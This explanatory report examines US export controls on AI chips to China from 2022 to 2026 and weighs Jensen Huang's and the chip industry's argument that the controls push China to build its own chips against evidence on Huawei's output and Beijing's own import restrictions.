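# The chip industry's argument that US export controls push China toward self-sufficiency

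## What do the US chip controls restrict?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, and of the machines that make them. These rules, known as export controls, ban some sales to foreign buyers and require a licence for others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules and has revised them at least once a year, mostly to tighten them but sometimes to loosen them. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, and the chip industry's trade bodies argue that the controls backfire by pushing China to build its own supply chain. Judging that argument requires knowing which parts of the supply chain the rules cover and what the US government wanted them to achieve.

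### How an AI chip is made

The Nvidia chip at the centre of this year's disputes is the H200. Nvidia designs it in California, using design software mostly from two other American firms, Synopsys and Cadence. Nvidia owns no chip factory. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes the H200 in Taiwan (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). In China, Huawei designs the rival Ascend chips, and SMIC is the main advanced chipmaker.

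Fabrication means printing circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer with light, etching them in, and repeating this for dozens of layers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells and which it has never had permission to ship to China. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other chipmaking equipment. The United States therefore does not control the whole supply chain either. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) acknowledges that the country cannot make enough chips, or enough advanced lithography and etching tools, to meet domestic demand.

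To be useful for AI, a finished processor needs a fast supply of data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Joining the processor and memory into one unit is called advanced packaging, and TSMC also does most of that. Memory and packaging limit supply even for buyers whom no rule restricts. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites S&P Global's finding that factory capacity, packaging and memory have all struggled to keep up with demand.

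Finally, most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, so a team that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt its code and learn new tools.

Several of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that so few companies can perform them that those companies can cut others off. Many of these suppliers are outside the United States. BIS applies its controls to them through the "foreign direct product" rules, which put foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction if certain American technology, software or equipment was used to make them. Where those rules don't apply, the US government needs the Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese governments to cooperate.

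Two trade bodies speak for the companies along this chain. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents 99% of the US chip industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of chip firms elsewhere, according to its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022). SEMI is an international association whose core members supply the factories with equipment and materials. Broadly, SIA's members lose sales when Washington restricts chips, and SEMI's members lose sales when it restricts machines. SIA responded mildly to the controls at first, saying it understood the security goal and asking the government to apply the rules narrowly and together with other countries.

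### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The first package came on 7 October 2022. It effectively banned exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment Chinese chipmakers needed to produce their own (BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs*, 2025). The ban covered only chips that exceeded both of two limits, one on computing speed and one on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia kept its chips' computing speed, slowed their data link, and sold the resulting A800 and H800 to China.

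A year later BIS closed that gap with the rule published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The test of the data link went. In its place came a second test, of performance relative to the chip's area, alongside the main one, "total processing performance" (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers used

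An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives its total processing performance (TPP), about 15,800. The 2023 rule covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and many weaker chips if they had high performance for their size. BIS also extended the licence requirement to about forty other countries, and to firms headquartered in China wherever they took delivery, so that these firms could not avoid it by buying through subsidiaries in third countries.

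Nvidia again designed a chip to fit just within the limit. The H20 has a TPP just under 2,400, about a seventh of the H200's, but it has fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model.

The next round, in December 2024, restricted the inputs China needs to make its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), in force from 2 December, required a licence for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time. BIS also added more types of chipmaking equipment and claimed jurisdiction over more machines made abroad. This round matters more for Chinese self-sufficiency (the country's ability to make the AI chips it needs without foreign chips, memory, equipment or software) than most of the headlines about Nvidia. A ban on finished chips gives China a reason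 to make its own, which a ban on memory and machines makes harder.

The AI diffusion rule, issued in the last week of the Biden administration in January 2025, mostly concerned countries other than China. It divided the world into three tiers and put China in the one that could buy none of the controlled items. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for top chips and the first controls on the weights of closed AI models (the trained parameters that a developer keeps private). According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions.

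Exporters were to comply with the diffusion rule from 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Huang, who was calling the controls "a failure", praised the decision. It did not open the Chinese market, because the older restrictions on China stayed in place. The diffusion rule had restated some of those restrictions, so exporters could not be sure which parts of it still applied to them. As late as June 2026, BIS had to confirm that Chinese-headquartered firms abroad still needed licences, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

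In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a charge of $5.5 billion, and Huang put the lost revenue at about $15 billion. By July the administration had reversed itself and promised licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

### The H200 exception

In December 2025 Trump went much further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% cut for the US Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into law on 15 January 2026. Until then it had reviewed such applications under a "presumption of denial", which in practice meant rejecting them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth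 below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Those limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over them; a B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

The conditions are strict as written. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. The Chinese buyer must screen its own cloud customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of every shipment.

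That last condition explains how the United States can charge an import tariff on chips bound for China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the new policy applies only to exports from the United States, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent to China from anywhere else. So chips for Chinese buyers go to the United States first, where they incur a 25% tariff. The tariff applies to chips not meant for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026). Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules this out, according to EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026). The tariff thus has much the same effect as an export tax, which the US Constitution forbids.

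Nvidia exported few H200 chips to China at first. The Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance, but in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that shipments were "trivial" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In the quarter to 26 July, the shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In the next quarter, to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation, even though Beijing was by then limiting the imports itself.

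### The rules of November 2026

All the earlier controls governed where chips go, so a Chinese company could still rent time on Nvidia chips in, say, Malaysia and train a model over the internet. BIS filed a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule.

Anyone who supplies advanced US chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide "significant" compute (computing power for AI) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, at one site or across linked sites. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so Chinese firms can still rent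 modest amounts of compute without a licence, but not enough for frontier training. An operator that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence to switch them to Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres already serving Chinese firms at that scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The restriction is a licence requirement, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still approve exports. It affects cloud computing only indirectly, by limiting the supply of hardware. A bill that has passed the House would bring remote access directly under export control law, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

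Under the same rule, exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because of the risk of diversion, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies operating there. The rule also gives foundries fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for an outside designer is not a restricted AI chip, and it removes most of the AI diffusion rule, which the government stopped enforcing 18 months earlier. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the new restrictions to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. If that is even roughly right, the trade in chips for data centres abroad was far larger than the licensed trade with China.

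On 17 November, the day after BIS filed the rule, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Huang had resigned the week before. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Technopolis News interprets it as an attempt to avoid antagonizing Washington further. That fits with Nvidia announcing a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the new chair, Harvey Jones, on national security "making major changes in our marketplace". But China had already been refusing most deliveries, so Nvidia may have had little left to ship.

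Nvidia's halt probably still holds, though nobody at the company seems to have said so. Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, and in remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December he defended licensed sales to China, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). His defence of the policy doesn't show whether shipments have resumed. As of 5 December there is no public sign of a restart, and Kress's statement is still the company's most recent clear one on the halt. Nvidia made the decision to halt sales itself, and the January licensing policy is not among the changes that Morrison Foerster list, so in principle sales could resume without a new rule.

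Congress, by contrast, is pushing for tighter controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying at the 3 December hearing that if advanced chips were reaching China "that door must be slammed shut", and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accusing Huang of putting profit ahead of national security. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review chip licences, have the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on equipment.

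### What the controls are for

The US government has given more than one purpose for the controls. When BIS announced the first rules in 2022, it said they would restrict China's ability to buy and make high-end chips with military uses. A few weeks earlier, national security adviser Jake Sullivan had set the broader goal of keeping as large a US lead as possible in advanced chips.

By January 2026 the standard was lower. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the H200 policy by the need to maintain American technological superiority, and wrote that the conditions should keep the buyer's computing capabilities from *exceeding* those of the United States. A country can meet that standard while selling a rival a great many chips, but it can't do so and keep the largest possible lead. The emphasis shifted again in November, when the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access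 to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described closing a way around the existing restrictions while also promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commerce.

The controls can advance one of these aims without advancing the other. If China made more AI chips every year but its total compute still fell further behind America's, the controls would be achieving Sullivan's aim while becoming less effective at the 2022 aim of restricting what China can manufacture.

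## Why do Nvidia and the chip industry say the controls backfire?

The US government has judged its controls by how much they restrict Chinese chipmaking and how far America stays ahead. Jensen Huang judges them by how much of the world's AI runs on American hardware, and he argues that refusing to sell to China reduces that amount. His argument has four steps:

1. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's, or another local maker's, even if those are worse.
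2. The local makers gain revenue, government support and developers who write software for their chips.
3. Chinese AI companies tune their models to run best on Chinese chips.
4. Many of those models are free to download, so they spread abroad, and foreign buyers then choose the chips that run them best.

If the process stopped at the second step, Nvidia would lose one large market. The last two steps, which are still predictions, would turn that loss into a threat to American technology everywhere else. In *Jensen Huang*, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview of April 2026, Huang said that China's open models were still built on Nvidia's platform. He feared that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer of such models, would one day release one on Huawei's chips first.

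### How Huang's case developed

In May 2023, Huang told the *Financial Times* that Chinese companies unable to buy American chips would build their own. Nvidia named Huawei as a competitor for the first time in its February 2024 annual report. In May 2024, Huang said the limits on what Nvidia could sell in China had made the market there more competitive.

Huang explained the rest of his argument in May 2025, a month after the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), he said that the more machines use a computing platform, the more developers write software for it. That software makes the platform more useful, so more people buy it, which attracts more developers. Huang said half of the world's AI developers are in China, so a company that stays out of China gives half of them to a rival. That figure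 is imprecise, because elsewhere in the interview he said that half of the world's AI *researchers* are *Chinese* and that many of them work at American companies.

That same week, at the Computex trade fair in Taipei, Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. By October 2025 he was saying it had fallen to zero, and he repeated this in spring 2026, according to Wccftech. In November 2025 he said that China would win the AI race. He then softened this, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that America had to win by "winning developers worldwide", according to Tom's Hardware (2025).

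He wants to sell China only older generations of chips. He told Patel that the United States should always have the best chips, and the most of them, and should get them first. His disagreement with the defenders of the controls is therefore partly one of degree. His position also creates a difficulty for his own argument, because a China that could buy only last-generation chips would still have a reason to develop better ones.

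### What the market-share figures can show

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market can fall even if China makes no more chips than before. Suppose Chinese companies buy 100 AI chips a year, 95 from Nvidia and 5 from Huawei. If Washington bans Nvidia's sales and Huawei's output stays the same, Nvidia's share falls from 95% to zero and Huawei's rises from 5% to 100%, while China's supply of new chips shrinks by 95%. The shares would be the same if Huawei had replaced all 95 missing chips, so figures for Chinese output are needed to tell the two cases apart.

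Washington isn't solely responsible for Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market. Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission in August 2026 that the Chinese government had "restricted" purchases of the H200 chips that the US had licensed, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). When Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was asked in December 2025 whether Beijing would let companies buy the H200, he answered "We have no clue" (Taipei Times (2025)). If China rejects chips that the US allows it to buy, lifting the ban won't bring the market back, and the ban can't be the only reason buyers are turning to Huawei.

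The zero also covers only official sales into China. It leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries and those that smugglers bring in. People using those chips still write for CUDA, so Nvidia has lost a smaller share of its Chinese developers than of its Chinese sales. The figure also went out of date this autumn, when Nvidia's licensed sales to China picked up.

### Would CUDA keep Chinese developers?

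Huang's alternative to the controls depends on lock-in. He argues that if Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, they will go on writing software for CUDA, and the difficulty of switching will keep them there. Patel raised two counterexamples. Tesla and Apple sold excellent electric cars and phones in China, yet Chinese companies built their own and now dominate both markets.

Huang replied, "We are not a car." Drivers can change brands overnight, he said, but moving software from one kind of processor to another takes a great deal of time and effort. His examples were x86 and ARM, the processor designs behind most personal computers and phones, which have remained dominant for decades. The distinction is fair, but it applies to some customers more than others. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and that two of the three leading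 models at the time had been trained on Google's chips. Huang conceded that this was possible but said it took a lot of work. He then turned to buyers in the Middle East and the global south, who he said want a model that runs well out of the box.

So customers are most likely to stay with CUDA when they have few engineers to spare. China's leading AI companies, the customers Huang most wants to keep, have plenty of excellent engineers, as he often says. The fourth step of his reasoning is more convincing. A hospital group in Kenya that downloads a Chinese model probably won't rewrite it for different hardware, so if the model runs best on Huawei's chips, that is one reason, though only one, to buy them. Patel doubted that tuning could make up for chips several manufacturing generations behind Nvidia's. Huang replied that manufacturing matters less than people think. By his figures, Nvidia's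 Blackwell chips perform 50 times as well as the previous generation, although their transistors are only about 75% better.

Lock-in could also make the damage from a ban permanent. Once Chinese companies have paid to move their software to Huawei's platform, the switching costs that used to protect Nvidia will protect Huawei. If Huang is right about how hard it is to leave these platforms, lifting the controls in five years would not undo their effect. He told Patel that it was "not too late", which implies that it will be too late at some point.

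Huang told Patel that policies like the present controls had pushed the American telecoms industry out of most of the world, but he did not say which policies he meant. The history fits his argument poorly. Lucent, the largest American maker of network equipment, was badly hurt when the telecoms bubble burst in 2001 and merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Motorola sold most of its network business to Nokia Siemens Networks a few years later. No ban on sales to China caused either exit. The telecoms example does show that a country can lose such an industry and find it very hard to rebuild.

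### Can China both replace Nvidia's chips and depend on them?

Patel's sharpest objection was that Huang seemed to be making two different claims. One was that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China if allowed to compete, because Nvidia's chips are much better. The other was that China would be doing the same things without Nvidia anyway. Huang saw no conflict: "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have."

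That explains the buyers' behaviour, but not how much China loses by settling for its second choice, which is what defenders of the controls care about. Patel argued that better chips mean more compute, and more compute means better models. Huang answered that Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program. He then granted that selling them would send China compute, but asked "So what?", arguing that America would gain developers and technological leadership in return.

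Whether both statements can be true depends on how good Huawei's chips are. If Huawei can supply nearly everything Chinese companies need, a ban does China little harm, but China also has little reason to stay dependent on Nvidia. If Huawei can't, Chinese companies would depend on Nvidia, and each chip sold would give them compute they could not otherwise have had. Huang's argument needs Chinese chips to be good enough to train any model that Washington is worried about, but awkward enough to use that companies would pay for Nvidia's instead.

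He may be right that China is in that position. When Patel said Huawei's 910C chip had a third to half of the H200's performance, Huang replied that China uses more of them and has the electricity to run them. He said Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, and a month later he said China had "all the chips they need" (Fox Business).

Such claims can be checked against measured Chinese output. Critics in Congress make the opposite estimate. John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected to the H200 decision because the chips were "generations beyond" what China could make.

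Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects the idea of dependence altogether. He wrote in January, AsiaOne reports, that China will build its own chip industry whatever America does, but that this will take many years and selling it chips gives it a boost in the meantime. When Patel put this kind of reasoning to Huang, Huang replied that giving up a market because one might lose it later was a "loser attitude". That is a good answer for a company, which gains from every year of sales, but a government also has to consider what the buyer does with the chips during those years.

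Huang's argument has another problem. He has long said that the Chinese military would not rely on American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. But Beijing can apply the same reasoning to China's AI companies, and its restrictions on the H200 suggest that it does.

### How the trade bodies differ from Nvidia

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) makes a narrower case. It responded mildly to the first controls in 2022 but grew more critical. In July 2023 it asked the Biden administration to consult industry and check that the existing restrictions were narrow, clear and coordinated with allies before adding new ones. That October it warned that broad, unilateral controls encourage foreign customers to look elsewhere, which harms American companies without making the United States safer. In January 2025 it complained that the government had rushed out the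 AI diffusion rule without consulting industry, and said it would hand important markets to competitors. SIA also opposes the Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking exported chips.

These statements object specifically to "unilateral" controls. SIA's members sell many kinds of chips, and for most of them a Chinese customer can turn to a Korean, Japanese or European supplier. That problem would largely disappear if the allies adopted the same rules. Huang's problem would remain because his rival is Huawei, and a ban that every ally joined would leave Chinese companies with even fewer alternatives to Huawei's chips. By Huang's reasoning, a government could therefore do everything SIA asks for and still make matters worse.

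SIA's worry has numbers behind it. In a 2020 study for the association, Antonio Varas and Raj Varadarajan of the Boston Consulting Group estimated how much business Chinese customers would move to non-American suppliers over three to five years. They then worked out what the lost revenue would mean for research budgets and jobs, on the theory that American companies lead because large sales pay for large research budgets. They compared two cases:

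| US policy | Loss of world market share | Loss of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the restrictions of early 2020 | 8 percentage points | 16% |
| Ban all chip sales to China | 18 percentage points | 37% |

A complete ban would have cut the American share of the world market from 48% to about 30%. Varas and Varadarajan expected South Korea to take the lead first and thought China might overtake it in the long run.

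Washington never banned all chip sales, so nobody has tested the second forecast. The first looks wrong so far. The government kept the 2020 restrictions and added many more, yet American companies had about half of the world market in 2023, according to SIA's own figures. Demand for AI chips outside China has since made up for much of the lost business. This weakens the claim that losing Chinese sales must leave American research short of money, though the controls may still have done harm, since American companies might have sold even more without them.

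SEMI applies similar reasoning to chipmaking machines. When the US tightened its rules against Huawei in August 2020, SEMI warned that foreign customers would start to see American technology as unreliable and design it out of their products. Nvidia and SEMI's members have different interests in equipment controls, which cost SEMI's members sales but help Nvidia by holding back Huawei. Ben Thompson, who interviewed Huang for Stratechery, told him that restricting chips while letting China buy the machines to make them was "precisely backwards". Anyone who accepts Huang's four steps has good reason to agree, since selling chips weakens China's motive to make its own and withholding machines limits its ability to do so.

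### The money at stake

Huang told Stratechery that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year, roughly the size of Boeing. He said the H20 ban would cost the US government about $3 billion in taxes, in addition to Nvidia's own losses. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Nvidia's forecasts included no Chinese sales, so any sales the government allowed would add to those forecasts.

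Huang has so much to gain that he is a poor judge of his own case. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped a meeting with him in December 2025 and told reporters that Huang was not the person to ask for "objective advice" on selling technology to China, according to Brown's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*. Huang's lobbying also gives some grounds for suspicion. He says Americans should get the best chips first, but Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a statement on the Senate Banking Committee website, accuses him of lobbying to kill the GAIN AI Act, a bill meant to give American buyers priority.

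Huang's financial interest doesn't make the four steps false, but it is a reason to discount the claims that only he can vouch for, such as the market shares and Huawei's "millions" of chips, and to look for evidence from people with less at stake. Amodei has an interest too, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls deprive of compute, and Huang told Patel that the policy sacrificed a whole industry "for the benefit of one company".

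### What Huang told Congress in December 2026

Huang repeated the argument to the House on 1 December. According to AsiaOne, he wrote in his prepared remarks that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry and give Huawei an opening to develop competing products.

Two days later, in the Senate, he left most of this out. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), keeps the principle that the world's AI infrastructure should be "built on American technology", but does not mention Huawei or warn that a ban would strengthen Chinese chipmakers. When Senator Katie Britt asked why he supported sales to a country he considered a threat, he answered that older generations of American technology should be free to compete abroad if the government allowed it. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Britt called this "totally unacceptable".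 Huang did not withdraw the argument, and he may have judged that a committee investigating smuggling was the wrong audience for it.

Huang did change his account of smuggling. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of anyone diverting Nvidia's AI chips to China. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) describes years of such assurances. But he told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said this happened further down the supply chain, after other companies had built the chips into computers, and that he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers were not responsible (CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*).

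Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia's chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that the company did not want them to look inside some boxes. Huang maintained that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and said that Nvidia was still investigating. He also described Fleet Intelligence, a new Nvidia technology for checking where chips are, but acknowledged that some customers and countries might refuse it.

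The admission complicates the first step of his argument. Some Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips legally are evidently getting them through middlemen instead of buying from Huawei. They probably wouldn't do this if China already had all the chips it needed. But every smuggled chip gives China compute that the controls were supposed to withhold.

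## Have the controls made China self-sufficient in AI chips?

The controls haven't made China self-sufficient so far. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together, the 2026 chips will have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia makes this year, and about a third of them will use memory that Huawei stockpiled from foreign suppliers or smuggled in. These estimates are hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that China has all the chips it needs. He could still be right that the controls have sped up Chinese production, but this is harder to judge because Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022.

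### Chinese chip policy before and after 2022

In 2014 the Chinese government set up a national chip investment fund with about 139 billion yuan (about $22 billion at the time). In 2015 its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for the country to produce 70% of its core components and materials by 2025. When the government launched the fund and the plan, Chinese companies could buy almost any chip they wanted.

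The first American measures targeted individual companies. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed organisations without a licence. In 2020 it cut Huawei off from TSMC and added SMIC to the list. Huawei had already released the first version of CANN, its alternative to CUDA, in 2018. Beijing added a second round of about 204 billion yuan to its state chip fund in 2019, and a third of 344 billion in 2024, as much as the first two together. Spending was therefore already growing before the 2022 controls and continued to grow after them.

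Older kinds of chip are a useful comparison because the controls mostly leave them alone. According to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Chinese capacity for these chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and is now about half the world's total. CSIS gives three reasons why Chinese buyers are switching to local suppliers: the local chips have improved, the government pushes buyers to switch, and buyers fear future controls, which is the only reason of the three related to US policy.

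The change since 2022 has been much more abrupt for AI chips. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from them this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Its chairman, Eric Xu, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Forecasts of Chinese suppliers' share of the home market range from 50% (TrendForce, cited by CSIS) to 90% (Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). Those shares partly reflect Nvidia's lost sales, so Huawei's revenue is better evidence that it is selling more chips, though a shortage is also pushing up prices.

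### What happened to blacklisted companies

Economists have studied the Entity List more than the 2022 rules because it affects only some Chinese companies, which can be compared with the rest. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a New York Fed paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) matched 732 Chinese organisations on the Entity List and two related US lists to a database of who supplies whom. They then compared companies on the lists with similar companies that were not, before and after the listing. The companies on the lists lost American suppliers and found new Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. The American suppliers did not find replacement customers in the following three years, and lost a combined $130 billion in market value.

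This is what Huang's argument predicts, but a count of suppliers doesn't measure how good the new ones are. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to estimate that listing cut a Chinese firm's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%. Listing did not noticeably affect solvency, so the firms mostly survived. A weakness its authors acknowledge is that they couldn't see whether listed firms had moved business into new, unlisted companies.

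There is also evidence that controls encourage research. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese importers of those goods with importers of goods that narrowly avoided the restrictions. The affected firms raised research spending by 49% and patenting by 41%. However, more patents do not necessarily lead to working chips, and Chinese firms that relied on American co-inventors tend to patent less after losing them.

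All these studies compare some Chinese firms with others, so they can't measure the effect of government support that reached every firm. If the 2022 controls led Beijing to spend heavily on the whole industry, affected and unaffected firms would both have gained, and comparing them would not show that effect. The studies make it credible that controls push individual companies toward Chinese suppliers, but they can't show how much of the national drive for self-sufficiency is a reaction to US policy.

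### When Washington allowed sales and Beijing held back

The closest thing to a test came in summer 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. Many Chinese companies wanted to go back to Nvidia, but American restrictions were not the only obstacle. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July over alleged security flaws in the H20, and in September Beijing barred the big technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

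Observers disagreed about why Beijing imposed the ban. *High Stakes in the U.S. China AI Chip Race* took it as a sign that China trusted its own chips enough to do without American ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025), one of the most detailed defences of the controls, called it "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". It argued that China was so short of compute that any American chip would have helped, so Beijing must have been holding out for a better one.

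Washington then offered a better chip, the H200, and Beijing held back most of those too. In July 2026 officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could have limited numbers for training models, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference (running trained models). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The first deliveries arrived in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. By November several companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong.

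That last figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to late October works out to $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Nvidia may not yet have counted all the chips as sold, or the stockpile may be smaller than reported.

Chinese demand for AI chips was certainly strong. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. That is nearly three times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips this year.

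Beijing's refusal may show that the drive for self-sufficiency never depended on the controls. China set its targets in 2014 and 2015, and a government that wants its own industry will protect it whether or not foreigners are willing to sell. Alternatively, the controls may already have made the drive irreversible. Chinese officials had seen Huawei lose access to TSMC and the H20 go from legal to banned to legal within a few months, so they had good reason not to depend on Nvidia again.

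The timing somewhat favours the second reading. For years after 2014, Beijing subsidised Chinese chips without stopping anyone from buying Nvidia's, and it began turning American chips away only after Washington showed it would cut off supply. But in those years Beijing had little to protect, because no Chinese company made a serious rival to Nvidia's chips. It might have started blocking imports once Huawei had one, even without the controls. Letting in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while reserving inference for local suppliers is what a protectionist government would do.

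Either way, lifting the remaining controls probably wouldn't win back the market Huang wants.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output have risen sharply. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. In December the Council on Foreign Relations gave a central estimate of 400,000 and a deliberately "aggressive" one of 800,000. Epoch AI now puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000, so defenders of the controls badly underestimated the number of chips.

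The Council's estimates of Huawei's share were much closer. It had calculated that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and two million in 2026, it would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4% in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is just under 4%, with 6% at the top of its range. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip, according to its specifications.

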